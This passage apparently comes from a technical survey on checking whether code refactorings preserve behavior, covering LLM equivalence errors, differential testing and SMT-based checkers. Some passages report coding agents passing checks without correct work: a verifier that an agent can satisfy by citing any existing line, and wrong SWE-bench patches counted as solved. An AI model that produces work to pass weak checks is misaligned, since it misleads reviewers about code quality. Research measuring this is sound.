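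AGINT's advantage with Opus 4.8 is small enough that He and colleagues don't claim an effect. They ran AGINT three times but each alternative only once, so they can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The improvement was larger for GLM-5, a weaker open model. On SWE-bench-Live, GLM-5 caught about 10 of the 64 failing patches as a plain agent and about 28 with AGINT, but its false alarms also rose from about 4 to 12. A further experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from the new template and the rules for giving a verdict, not from keeping a permanent record of the findings.

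The program checks only that the cited file and line exist, so an agent can pass without understanding the code. In the Django example, an agent could cite line 340 of `dateformat.py`, mistake the function there for Python's built-in `format`, and still pass.

AGINT provides stronger evidence for tasks that allow code to run. The agent submits an input that should trigger a fault, and AGINT runs the code on that input and checks whether the fault occurs. He et al. tested it on 475 warnings from automatic code checkers about possible uses of a missing object. GLM-5 confirmed 293 warnings with AGINT and 253 with an ordinary command line. On 142 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, AGINT reproduced the fault in all the faulty programs and in none of the repaired ones. However, failing to reproduce a fault doesn't prove that the code is sound.

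## Why do models get equivalence wrong?

Some wrong verdicts come from missing information, such as a definition in a file the model never opened. Others come from mistakes about code the model did read, and a few are wrong under one definition of equivalence but right under another. A stronger model can fix only some of these errors.

### Errors on programs written by people

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published the most detailed analysis of wrong verdicts. Their PolyHuman collection covers 5,035 contest problems with solutions in C++, Java and Python, and in many of its pairs the two programs are in different languages. The labels come from the contest sites' tests, as they do for EquiBench's contest pairs.

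They tested nine models on pairs from 500 of the problems. This table shows six of the models, with the range of accuracy over the different languages and combinations:

| Model | Equivalent, same language | Equivalent, two languages | Inequivalent, same language | Inequivalent, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80–84% | 81–85% | 83–93% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59–66% | 62–64% | 91–94% | 86–92% |
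| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 50–60% | 53–62% | 65–71% | 55–63% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 30–53% | 22–48% | 52–76% | 59–81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 99–100% | 4–7% | 2–3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 2–3% | 1–2% |

Comparing programs in two languages was no harder for o4-mini than comparing programs in one. On equivalent pairs, its accuracy averaged 82% within a language and 83% across languages. On inequivalent pairs, it averaged 88% within a language and just over 90% across languages. The difficulty seems to come from comparing two independently written programs, whatever languages they use.

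When Sun and colleagues repeated 900 questions three times, o4-mini contradicted the label at least twice on 81 pairs, with 46 false acceptances and 35 false alarms. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected nine. The researchers read the model's explanations for the other 72 and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

| What went wrong | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Knowledge: misunderstood a language feature or built-in function | 11 |
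| Knowledge: lacked the relevant mathematics or algorithm | 5 |
| Knowledge: misunderstood what "equivalent" meant | 1 |
| Reasoning: concluded too early that similar approaches give the same results | 11 |
| Reasoning: misread the property that decides the case | 6 |
| Reasoning: missed a detail of the implementation | 21 |
| The label was wrong, and the model's verdict was defensible | 17 |

One knowledge failure involved `binarySearch`, a function that finds a number's position in a sorted array. If the number appears twice, the function may return either position. o4-mini assumed it would return a particular one and accepted a program whose next step depended on that position.

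In one case, o4-mini prematurely concluded that two programs were equivalent. It identified that both built their answer greedily, one with a priority queue and the other with a set, but did not check whether they made the same choices.

Missed details were the most common problem. In one pair, both programs collected the prime factors of numbers, but only one divided each number by the factors it had already found. This simplified code shows how much that can matter:

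```python
# Version 1
d = 2
while d * d <= x:
    if x % d == 0:
        found.add(d)
    d += 1

# Version 2
d = 2
while d * d <= x:
    while x % d == 0:
        found.add(d)
        x //= d          # x gets smaller
    d += 1
if x > 1:
    found.add(x)         # whatever is left is also a factor
```

For `x = 14`, version 1 finds only 2. Version 2 finds 2, reduces `x` to 7, and then adds 7. A model that classifies both versions as "a loop that finds factors" can miss this difference unless it tracks the value of `x`.

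Newer models solved some of these cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the three models to give the labeled answer on 17 pairs, 14 of which had been classed as reasoning failures. Gemini 3 Flash was the only one to do so on 12 pairs, half of which had been classed as knowledge failures. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they show that a different model can fix both kinds of error. The categories are somewhat uncertain, because a model's written explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict.

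### Resemblance and misleading names

Models are more likely to judge two programs equivalent when their code is similar, even if the programs behave differently. Sun and colleagues estimated this effect for o4-mini on pairs in the same language, controlling for the correct answer, problem difficulty, language and code length. Each step up on their scale of code similarity raised the odds of an "equivalent" verdict by about 24%. Real inequivalence had a much larger effect, cutting those odds by a factor of about 43 on a problem of average difficulty.

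Names can mislead a model too. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave small models 20 short functions and asked what each would return for a given input. They also prepared versions with meaningless names and versions with misleading ones, and compared the models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment:

| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
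|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |

Meaningless names barely affected these two models, but misleading names lowered their scores by 11 to 12 percentage points. The students' scores fell by about 2 points. This problem is realistic in refactoring because a function often keeps its old name after what it does has changed.

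*When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that even large models usually became less accurate at predicting a program's results when researchers disguised the names in its code. One explanation it offers is that familiar names help a model recall code it saw in training. If so, part of the original score came from memory, and the score on disguised code better measures how well the model can follow code.

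### Unfamiliar languages and libraries

Models also depend on familiar keywords. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), models had to predict how small programs in a C-like language would end. Accuracy fell by a median of 19 or 32 percentage points when the researchers swapped or obscured the usual keywords.

Newer models handle an unfamiliar language fairly well if the prompt explains its rules. For their study of equivalence proofs, Wang and colleagues designed two small languages that use unusual symbols for ordinary operations. One also reverses every condition, so an `if` block runs when its condition is false. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, correctly predicted the outputs of both programs in over 90% of pairs.

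All five models in that study also correctly judged at least 66% of the pairs, sometimes with gaps in their arguments. But every pair was equivalent, so these results don't show whether the models would have noticed a difference.

A missing rule is therefore easier to fix than faulty reasoning, provided someone notices it is missing. An agent can look up the documentation for `binarySearch`, but nothing in o4-mini's explanation suggested a need to check.

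### Several edits at once

A refactoring often combines many small changes, any of which could be faulty. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun et al., 2026) tested how well models keep track of these changes, starting with 418 short Python functions and using nine kinds of edit.

Four of the edits change behavior:

- Swap `+` with `-` and `*` with `/`.
- Replace the first `True` with `False`, or the first `False` with `True` if there is no `True`.
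- Swap `and` with `or`.
- Reverse comparisons, for example from `<` to `>`.

The other five preserve it:

- Rename the most common variable.
- Insert an assignment that nothing uses.
- Insert an `if` block that never runs.
- Rewrite `a > b` as `b < a`.
- Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

Each modified program contains one to five different edits, at most one of which changes its behavior. The researchers ran tests after every edit to confirm that the edit had the intended effect. As in CETBench, the "equivalent" labels are only as reliable as the tests. The full benchmark has 67,658 pairs, and the researchers tested five models on a balanced sample of 4,500.

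The models had three tasks. They had to decide whether two programs were equivalent, name the edit that had changed the behavior of an inequivalent pair, and list all the edits in the order they were applied. For the last two tasks, the prompt described all nine edits. All scores in this table come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Detects equivalence | Names the responsible edit | Rebuilds the sequence | Rebuilds a five-edit sequence |
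|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.69% | 93.47% | 26.82% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.16% | 97.07% | 39.27% | 1.11% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.71% | 54.44% | 25.11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.93% | 22.67% | 3.09% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.49% | 61.07% | 19.96% | 0% |

Mistral-Small-24B was only five points behind the best model at detecting equivalence, but it named the edit that broke equivalence in barely half of the cases. It was right 94% of the time when there was one edit and about 35% of the time when there were five. A developer who acted on its explanation would often alter a harmless edit and leave the faulty one in place.

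Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four edits that can change behavior. It often picked harmless edits, such as the renaming, instead.

When Qwen3-235B reasoned step by step, its accuracy at detecting equivalence stayed above 99% as the number of edits rose from one to five, but without that reasoning it fell from 98.3% to 79.3%. On inequivalent pairs with five edits, step-by-step reasoning raised the rate at which the model named the responsible edit from 18.2% to 91.3%. In short functions, accumulated edits are therefore mostly a problem for weaker models and for models that answer immediately.

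### Is rebuilding the sequence a fair test?

The five-edit sequence task, on which models score near zero, measures more than an understanding of what code does. Two orders of the same edits often produce almost identical programs. In an example from Saghatchian and colleagues, one edit rewrites a comparison and another inserts an `if` block that never runs. The inserted block contains a variable named `cursor_scale` if the comparison is rewritten first, or `token_depth` if the block is inserted first.

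The benchmark's software picks this name by hashing the program's text at that moment, which produces a seemingly arbitrary number. The prompt doesn't give the hash formula. In this example, the name is the only clue to the order of those two edits, so a model can only guess. Every five-edit sequence inserts unused code at least once, so the problem could affect many of the longest sequences.

A simple calculation shows how much of the decline the order could explain. Suppose a model always identified the right edits but put them in a random order, and only one order counted as correct:

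| Number of edits | Score from guessing the order | GPT-OSS-120B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 62.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B's scores fall in much the same way. Guessing would score somewhat higher than the figures in the middle column, because the benchmark sometimes accepts more than one order. The low scores don't show whether the model recognized all the edits, but scoring its list of edits without regard to order would.

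Even without the hash, a program's history is different from its behavior. A developer can understand exactly what two versions do without knowing which line changed first. Naming the edit that changed the behavior is a much better test, because it requires the model to connect the change to its cause.

### Longer chains and newer models

Newer models still have trouble with accumulation when the programs are longer. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) started with pairs of Java methods that human reviewers had labeled, and combined up to ten pairs into one by feeding the result of each method into the next. A combined pair is equivalent if all its parts are, and inequivalent if exactly one part differs.

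GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 98.8% on single pairs to 72.3% on chains of ten. Nearly all of the decline came from equivalent chains, where accuracy dropped to about half, while accuracy on inequivalent chains stayed close to 100%. If the model had judged each of the ten parts separately with 98.8% accuracy, it would have gotten about 89% of the equivalent chains right, so combining the parts made them harder to judge.

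Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. Fang and colleagues confirmed the labels by running tests, and each step in a chain of ten could introduce a real difference that the tests missed.

### Differences noticed but dismissed

Sometimes a model finds the fault and then wrongly argues that it isn't one. The best figures on this come from a related task, checking single C programs for faults such as invalid memory access and endless loops. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 500 such questions, half about programs with a real fault.

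The models missed 1,069 faults in one run of the experiment. In 44% of these misses, the model never considered the case that triggers the fault. In 27%, it identified the fault but dismissed it. Another 19% came from incorrect reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the explanations into these categories, and the researchers reviewed some responses by hand.

One of the dismissed faults was in this code:

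```c
struct compstat cstats;               // 40 bytes long
memset((void *)(&cstats), 0, 41UL);   // sets 41 bytes to zero
```

Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, correctly calculated that the second line writes one byte too many. It then called this acceptable because the extra byte was probably in memory that the program could use. The program may run without crashing, but the prompt defined any access outside the object as a violation.

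This also happens in equivalence checking, where it was one of the three main causes of the remaining errors made by Ugare and Chandra's agent.

Stronger models miss fewer faults. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 92% and Qwen3-Coder-30B caught 39%. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-OSS-20B caught 84% and Mistral Large 3, with more than 30 times as many parameters, caught 50%. Longer programs are harder even for Opus 4.7, which caught 83% of the faults in programs of more than 100 lines. Bayer and colleagues grouped the causes for all 14 models together, so it is unclear whether stronger models also dismiss a smaller share of the faults they find.

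In this experiment, a reasoning phase did not help by itself. Qwen3-8B caught 49% of the faults without one and 48% with one. After training on about 3,200 records of a verification tool finding bugs, it caught 67% with a reasoning phase.

### A bias toward one answer

Some models give nearly the same verdict whatever the code does. In SCRBench, GPT-4.1-nano was right on 11.64% of the equivalent pairs and 99.33% of the inequivalent ones. Part of the problem was the prompt, which included a worked example with the answer "no". Without the example, the model was right on 31.16% of the equivalent pairs and 98.22% of the inequivalent ones, still a strong bias toward "no".

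Yet GPT-4.1-nano named the responsible edit more often than Mistral-Small-24B did. It could often find the important difference when told that one existed. Its main weakness was recognizing that other differences were harmless.

Mistral-7B had the opposite bias in the cross-language study and accepted almost everything. Both models would score close to 50% on a balanced benchmark, but Mistral-7B would approve almost every bug, while the other model would overwhelm a reviewer with false alarms.

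The wording of a prompt can also create a bias. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether code met a written requirement, using a correct and a faulty version of each program. They compared three prompts. These are the error rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems:

| The prompt asks for | GPT-4o: correct code rejected | GPT-4o: faulty code accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct code rejected | Claude Sonnet 4.5: faulty code accepted |
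|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 73.2% | 0% | 36.0% | 0.6% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected almost three-quarters of the correct programs. Across all models and problem sets, 14% of the mistaken rejections cited an unstated requirement.

In CETBench, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had the opposite effect and made it accept more faulty edits. The difference may arise because Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't improve the verdict. Their request for a fix may also have suggested that something was broken. These effects depend on the task and the prompt, so a team should measure both error rates with the exact prompt it plans to use.

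### Unseen code and different definitions

However long a model reasons about a diff, it can't determine what is in code it hasn't read, such as the second `format` function in the Django example or the outside programs that use a Python library.

Disagreements over definitions can look like errors as well, as in the 13 PolyHuman pairs whose contest problems allowed several correct answers.

Sistla and colleagues use a stricter definition, which compares the final values of a chosen set of variables and not just the program's visible output. This can matter even for a simple change to a loop:

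```python
for i in range(3):       # i is 2 at the end
    print(i)

i = 0
while i < 3:             # i is 3 at the end
    print(i)
    i += 1
```

Both loops print 0, 1 and 2. SCRBench counts this kind of edit as preserving behavior if the tests still pass. A checker that compares the final value of `i` would reject it, correctly if later code used `i`.

### Which causes a better model can fix

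The evidence is uneven. Experiments clearly show that reasoning helps with accumulated edits, but most of the evidence on misleading names comes from small models. Some errors also have more than one cause. For instance, Devstral 2's verdict on the extra byte came from both a dismissed difference and a disagreement about what counts as a fault.

| Cause | Measured effect | Does a stronger model or longer reasoning help? | Does it need outside information? |
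|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on surface similarity | Misleading names cost two small models 11–12 points | Probably, but there is little evidence for leading models | No |
| Accumulated edits | Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-235B fell from 98% to 79% | Yes for short functions, only partly for long chains | No |
| Missing language knowledge | 11 of the 55 persistent o4-mini errors that weren't labeling mistakes | Partly | Often: documentation or library code |
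| Unseen context | GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" for 18 of 44 diffs from large Java projects, often for this reason | Only if the model can look up the missing code | Yes: callers, other files and settings |
| Differences noticed but dismissed | 27% of 1,069 missed faults in C programs | Unclear | Sometimes: a precise statement of what counts as a fault |
| A different notion of equivalence | 13 of 72 persistent disagreements between o4-mini and the labels | No | Yes: a definition from whoever asks for the verdict |

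## What can differential testing establish?

Running the two prime-factor loops on 14 shows that they differ, with no need to trace the code. Differential testing repeats this comparison on many inputs.

### The procedure

Etemadi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mokav*, describe two contest submissions that differ in one line. Both divide one whole number by another, round the result and check whether it is odd. With renamed variables, the lines are:

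```python
s = int(a / b)     # first version
s = int(a // b)    # second version
```

In Python, `/` gives a floating-point number, which holds about 16 significant digits, while `//` divides whole numbers exactly. The two versions agree on all positive numbers of ordinary size. But if `a` is 9,007,199,254,740,993 and `b` is 1, the version with `/` rounds to a number ending in 992, which is even, while the version with `//` returns the original odd number.

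The versions also differ for negative numbers, since −7 divided by 2 becomes −3 in the first and −4 in the second. Whether that matters depends on whether `a` can be negative, so a tester first has to know which inputs are valid. DIFUZZI, the tool for Python and Java that Dristi and Dwyer released in October 2026, automates this step and most of the others. The full procedure has six steps:

1. **Infer the valid inputs.** In DIFUZZI, a language model reads the old program and at least one example input, then writes a generator that turns random bytes into inputs. For a binary search, the generator makes sorted lists of distinct numbers and picks a target that is sometimes in the list and sometimes not. DIFUZZI tries the generator on 100 random byte strings and returns any errors to the model for repair. If no generator passes within three attempts, DIFUZZI stops without a result.
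2. **Generate inputs.** A fuzzer, a program that produces test inputs in bulk, supplies the bytes. By default, DIFUZZI stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.
3. **Run both versions** on each input.
4. **Remove harmless differences.** DiffTestGen, a Python tool by Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, deletes timestamps from the output. It also runs each test again and discards any whose result has changed.
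5. **Compare the results.** DIFUZZI compares return values or printed output and reports the share of inputs on which the versions agree. Anything below 100% means that they are not equivalent.
6. **Shrink the counterexample.** The tester removes pieces of a failing case for as long as the difference remains. Oliveira and colleagues did this with whole programs, deleting code and reapplying the refactoring each time. They reduced the `WordList` bug, which came from a library of over 3,000 lines, to a 15-line program.

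How a tool carries out these steps determines what it can find. DIFUZZI accepts a generator only if the old program runs normally on the generator's trial inputs, and when both programs fail, it counts them as agreeing even if their errors differ. In Dristi and Dwyer's evaluation, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the old program fail, so it barely tested error handling. Unlike DIFUZZI, DiffTestGen compares the types of errors.

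### SafeRefactor

SafeRefactor applies the same idea to Java classes. As Soares, Gheyi and Massoni (2013) explain in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, the tool first checks that the new version compiles. It then finds the methods with identical signatures in both versions and passes them to Randoop, which generates tests from random sequences of method calls. Randoop runs for two seconds by default, and SafeRefactor then runs the resulting tests on both versions.

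UFCG's *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, the website of the Brazilian university group behind the tool, includes this example:

```java
int m(boolean b) {
    int x = 42;
    try {
        if (b) { x = 23; throw new Exception(); }
    } catch (Exception e) { return x; }
    return x;
}
```

Eclipse's Extract Method moved the `if` statement into a new method `n` and replaced it with `x = n(b, x)`. When `b` is true, `n` sets its own copy of `x` to 23 and then throws the exception, so it never returns the new value. The original `m(true)` returns 23, and the refactored version returns 42. SafeRefactor generated 91 tests, and 89 of them failed on the refactored version.

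Soares and colleagues ran SafeRefactor on 153,444 automatic refactorings of small generated programs and found 63 bugs in Eclipse, NetBeans and a research tool that made refactorings change a program's behavior. Soares (2010) also used it to check seven refactorings of real Java programs whose developers had used refactoring tools and unit tests to preserve behavior. SafeRefactor found a behavior change in one of them, in the 23,000-line drawing program JHotDraw.

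Because of the matching-signature rule, SafeRefactor can test a renamed method only through other methods that call it.

### The chance of missing a difference

The `m` bug is easy to find because half of the possible inputs expose it. Rarer differences are harder to find. Suppose two programs give different results on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently at random. Each input misses the difference with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

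| Share of inputs that reveal the change | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Chance that 2,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Almost 0% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 14% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 82% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 98% | About 300,000 |

Dristi and Dwyer reported failure rates of 19% to 35% using tests of this size, which could easily have missed differences in the lower rows.

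The last column can also be read in reverse. If two versions of a program give the same results on 2,000 random inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 0.15% of inputs. For a function that runs a million times a day on similar inputs, that still allows up to about 1,500 changed results a day.

The value of *p* depends on how the inputs are generated. In the division example with `b` set to 1, if the generator picks values of `a` up to a million, *p* is zero and no number of tests will find the difference. If it picks values above 9,007,199,254,740,992, every odd number reveals the difference and *p* is one half.

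### Choosing better inputs

Testers can improve the odds of finding a difference by trying boundary values, such as zero, an empty list or the largest allowed number. If a refactoring changes `x < limit` to `x <= limit`, the versions differ only when `x` equals the limit. A random 32-bit number has a one in 4.3 billion chance of equaling the limit, but a tester who tries the limit itself finds the bug in one test.

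Coverage guidance is more general. The fuzzer records which parts of the code each input runs, keeps any input that reaches new code, and alters it to make further inputs. Suppose a change affects only text beginning with "REF", and the program checks one letter at a time. Three random bytes spell "REF" once in about 16.8 million attempts. A guided fuzzer keeps the first input that starts with "R", because it gets past the first check, and then alters it until the second letter is "E". If each attempt picks one of the three bytes at random and replaces it with a random value, each letter takes 768 attempts on average, so the fuzzer needs about 2,300 to find all three.

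The formula does not apply to tests chosen in these ways. It holds only if every test has the same chance of revealing the difference and no test influences another, but a guided fuzzer builds each input from earlier ones. Guided tests usually find more differences, but there is no equally simple way to calculate how strongly agreement on them supports equivalence.

Coverage guidance doesn't help with the division example either, because any input runs the whole line. DIFUZZI's inputs covered an average of 96% of the branches in the old Python programs and 99% in the Java ones, but a line can run many times without receiving the value that exposes a fault.

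Another way to use a limited number of tests well is to concentrate on code that the refactoring could affect. Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues (2014), in *Making refactoring safer through impact analysis*, built a version of SafeRefactor that does this. In one program, the original tool spread half a second of testing over 714 methods and missed a behavior change that it found when given three seconds. The new version found the change in half a second. But it missed a different change because it had excluded a simple method needed to observe the result.

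### Letting a model write the test

A language model can also read both versions and suggest an input on which their outputs should differ. Etemadi and colleagues' tool, Mokav, starts with an example input on which the two programs agree. It runs both programs on the example and gives the model any variable values that occur in only one of them. The model then proposes ten new inputs. If none of them produces different outputs, Mokav prompts the model again with the results, for up to ten rounds.

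Mokav was tested on 1,535 pairs of Python contest programs, each consisting of a programmer's last wrong answer and first accepted one. Using GPT-3.5, it found an input on which the two programs gave different outputs for 58.9% of the pairs in the first round and 81.7% after ten. Using GPT-4o, it reached 85.5%. Pynguin, a conventional test generator, reached 4.9%.

The example input contributed most to this result. Without it, and without the execution data that depends on it, GPT-3.5's success rate fell to 26.3%, mainly because the model lacked information about what kind of input the programs expected. Removing only the execution data reduced the rate to 79.4%, so much of the gain over ten rounds probably came from having more attempts. Success also fell with program length, from 96% for the shortest tenth of the pairs to 72% for the longest tenth.

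No configuration found an input that distinguishes the two programs in the division pair, or in 177 other pairs. Etemadi and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the precise arithmetic needed to find such an input.

In a real project, the first obstacle is often getting a test to reach the changed code. Hu and colleagues tested 439 pull requests from four Python libraries. An earlier tool, Testora, exposed a behavioral difference in 251, and generating almost five times as many tests raised that to 277. DiffTestGen also tells the model which public functions lead to the changed code. It exposed differences in 350 pull requests with less than a quarter as many tests as the larger Testora run. It cost about four cents and took about 16 minutes per pull request.

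Most of these differences were intentional, since pull requests often add features or fix bugs. Hu and colleagues examined the 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference and confirmed five bugs. A pure refactoring is easier to judge because it isn't supposed to change the program's behavior.

### Wrong patches among "solved" tasks

Comparing behavior has also exposed faults in patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that three coding agents had written and SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed.

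The tool PatchDiff has a model write tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found a difference from the developers' fix in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a later audit, reports that the full set of developer tests had missed 215 of these.

One patch was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. When a setting called `evaluate` was off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. PatchDiff produced a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version correctly rejects but the agent's version accepts.

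Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all the patches that passed were wrong, so the 29.6% is not an error rate. They examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, usually a sign that the issue didn't specify what should happen.

Later work tries to strengthen the benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (2026) creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them. Some errors come from the software that reads the test logs rather than from weak tests. *UTBoost* (2025) found that this software had counted 79 faulty patches in SWE-bench Verified as passing.

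### Code that is hard to compare

All these tools have to run the code and observe the relevant behavior. This is straightforward for a function that takes one number and returns another, but harder in several common situations.

Some differences appear only after a particular sequence of calls. Mongiovi and colleagues compared two versions of a queue that holds three items. In one version, all queues accidentally shared storage. A test revealed this by adding one item to the first queue and then three to a second, where the last item no longer fitted. Testing one queue at a time would not have revealed the difference.

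Comparing return values can also miss changes in behavior. *SemaDiff* describes a change in an Apache library in which a method began returning a fixed-size view of its internal data instead of a fresh copy of a list. The contents are identical, so a simple comparison passes, but a caller that tries to add an item to the returned list now gets an error.

Differential testing can miss concurrency bugs because the result of a multithreaded program can depend on which thread gets ahead. Soares designed SafeRefactor for sequential programs only. DiffTestGen reruns tests to remove unreliable ones, which can discard the evidence of a new concurrency bug, because such a bug often appears in only some runs. PatchDiff keeps a test if it passes 20 times with one patch and fails at least once in 20 runs with the other, but a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only an 18% chance of appearing in those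 20 runs.

**Timing and hardware.** Comparing outputs won't show that a slower version may miss a deadline, because it can still return the same values. Testing code that controls a device requires the device or a simulator, and the simulator may not reproduce the behavior that matters.

In Python's floating-point arithmetic, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. An exact comparison reports a difference that most users would consider harmless. Allowing a small tolerance removes the false alarm but can hide a real problem if the program later checks whether the total is greater than 0.6.

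### Tests and verdicts on the same changes

A valid, repeatable counterexample proves that two programs are not equivalent. Tests that find no difference are not conclusive, and neither is a model's verdict. However, a model can judge code that nobody is able to run, while differential testing requires running both programs.

Dristi and Dwyer compared the two methods on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. Half of the pairs differed by one automatic edit, and the other half were separately written solutions to the same problem. They asked three models to score how similar each pair's behavior was and to supply counterexamples:

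| | DIFUZZI | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences detected, one edit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Differences detected, separate solutions | 92% | 82% | 75% | 51% |
| Valid counterexamples, one edit | 100% | 93% | 90% | 43% |
| Valid counterexamples, separate solutions | 100% | 86% | 72% | 11% |

The detection rates may overstate how well the models detect differences. Any score below 1 counted as detecting a difference, so a model that gave every pair 0.99 would have had a 100% detection rate. Dristi and Dwyer don't report how often the models scored equivalent pairs below 1.

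The models did better than the tests in *SemaDiff*'s comparison on 183 Java commits. Existing tests often can't run on both versions of a refactored project, because a test that calls a renamed method won't compile with one of them. *SemaDiff* has GPT-5 write a small class that uses the changed code through public methods available in both versions, and then write tests for that class. This also avoids some difficult setup. In one commit, the project's own code reached the changed method only after connecting to a mail server, while the new class called it directly.

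| | Behavior changes caught | Warnings that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests | 59% | 100% | 76% |
| Verdicts from three models | 77–92% | 81–84% | 78–86% |

When the tests found no difference, the commit had preserved behavior only about 69% of the time. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it told GPT-5 to write only passing tests for a pure refactoring. If the model misjudged a change as harmless, the prompt didn't ask it to look for a counterexample. The researchers also counted any added functionality as a behavior change, which the tests would usually miss because a test that has to compile with both versions usually can't call anything new.

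Testing can confirm a model's warning, as in the Java study by Gheyi and colleagues, which required a test that distinguished the two versions for every claimed behavior change. Testing is less likely to catch a change the model wrongly accepts if the same model chooses the tests. A fuzzer that keeps generating inputs after the model has accepted the change can still find a difference the model missed.

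## What can symbolic equivalence checkers establish?

A symbolic equivalence checker treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and looks for any value that makes the two programs behave differently. A fuzzer compares the programs only on the inputs it generates.

Programs that search a sorted list often need the midpoint of two positions. Here are two ways to calculate it in Java:

```java
int mid1(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
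int mid2(int a, int b) { return a + (b - a) / 2; }
```

Suppose 0 ≤ a ≤ b. In ordinary whole-number arithmetic, the two results are the same. But a Java `int` has 32 bits, so its largest value is 2³¹ − 1, and a sum above that wraps around to a negative number.

To compare the functions, a checker passes a formula to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true:

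0 ≤ a ∧ a ≤ b ∧ (a + b)/2 ≠ a + (b − a)/2

In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, each number is a "bit-vector" of 32 bits, so the arithmetic wraps around as it does in Java:

```
(declare-const a (_ BitVec 32))
(declare-const b (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (bvsle #x00000000 a))                  ; 0 <= a
(assert (bvsle a b))                           ; a <= b
(assert (distinct
  (bvsdiv (bvadd a b) #x00000002)              ; (a + b) / 2
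  (bvadd a (bvsdiv (bvsub b a) #x00000002))))  ; a + (b - a) / 2
(check-sat)
```

The last condition requires the results to differ, so any solution is a counterexample. One solution is a = b = 2³⁰. The sum is 2³¹, which wraps around to −2³¹, so `mid1` returns −2³⁰, while `mid2` returns the correct midpoint, 2³⁰.

Tests on small numbers can't find this difference. The functions disagree exactly when a + b is at least 2³¹, so b must be at least 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. A tester could try all 501,501 valid pairs of numbers up to 1,000 without seeing the difference. A fuzzer that draws uniformly from all valid pairs would find it almost immediately, because about half of those pairs expose it.

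If every caller passes numbers below 2³⁰, we can add the condition b < 2³⁰ to the formula. The solver then reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, meaning it has no solution. This proves that the functions agree on all 5.8 × 10¹⁷ remaining pairs. Testing them one by one, at a billion per second, would take about 18 years.

The solver avoids this by "bit-blasting", which turns each number into 32 true-or-false variables and each operation into a circuit of logic gates. It then searches for a setting of the variables that satisfies the whole circuit. Each contradiction it finds rules out many settings at once.

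Some tools also calculate how much of the input range a change affects. *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a method that found the exact limits of agreement for 36 of 44 program pairs in one benchmark and 20 of 21 in another. Listing solutions individually is much less practical, since it produced an average of 14,871 within a two-minute limit, while the midpoint functions differ on more than 10¹⁸ input pairs.

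### Following every path

Most programs have branches, so one formula for the whole program can get complicated. Symbolic execution follows each path separately, recording the condition for taking it and the result as a formula. Glock, Pichler and Pinzger (2024), in *PASDA*, give this example, slightly simplified here:

```java
double v1(double x) {
    if (x <= 0) return 1;
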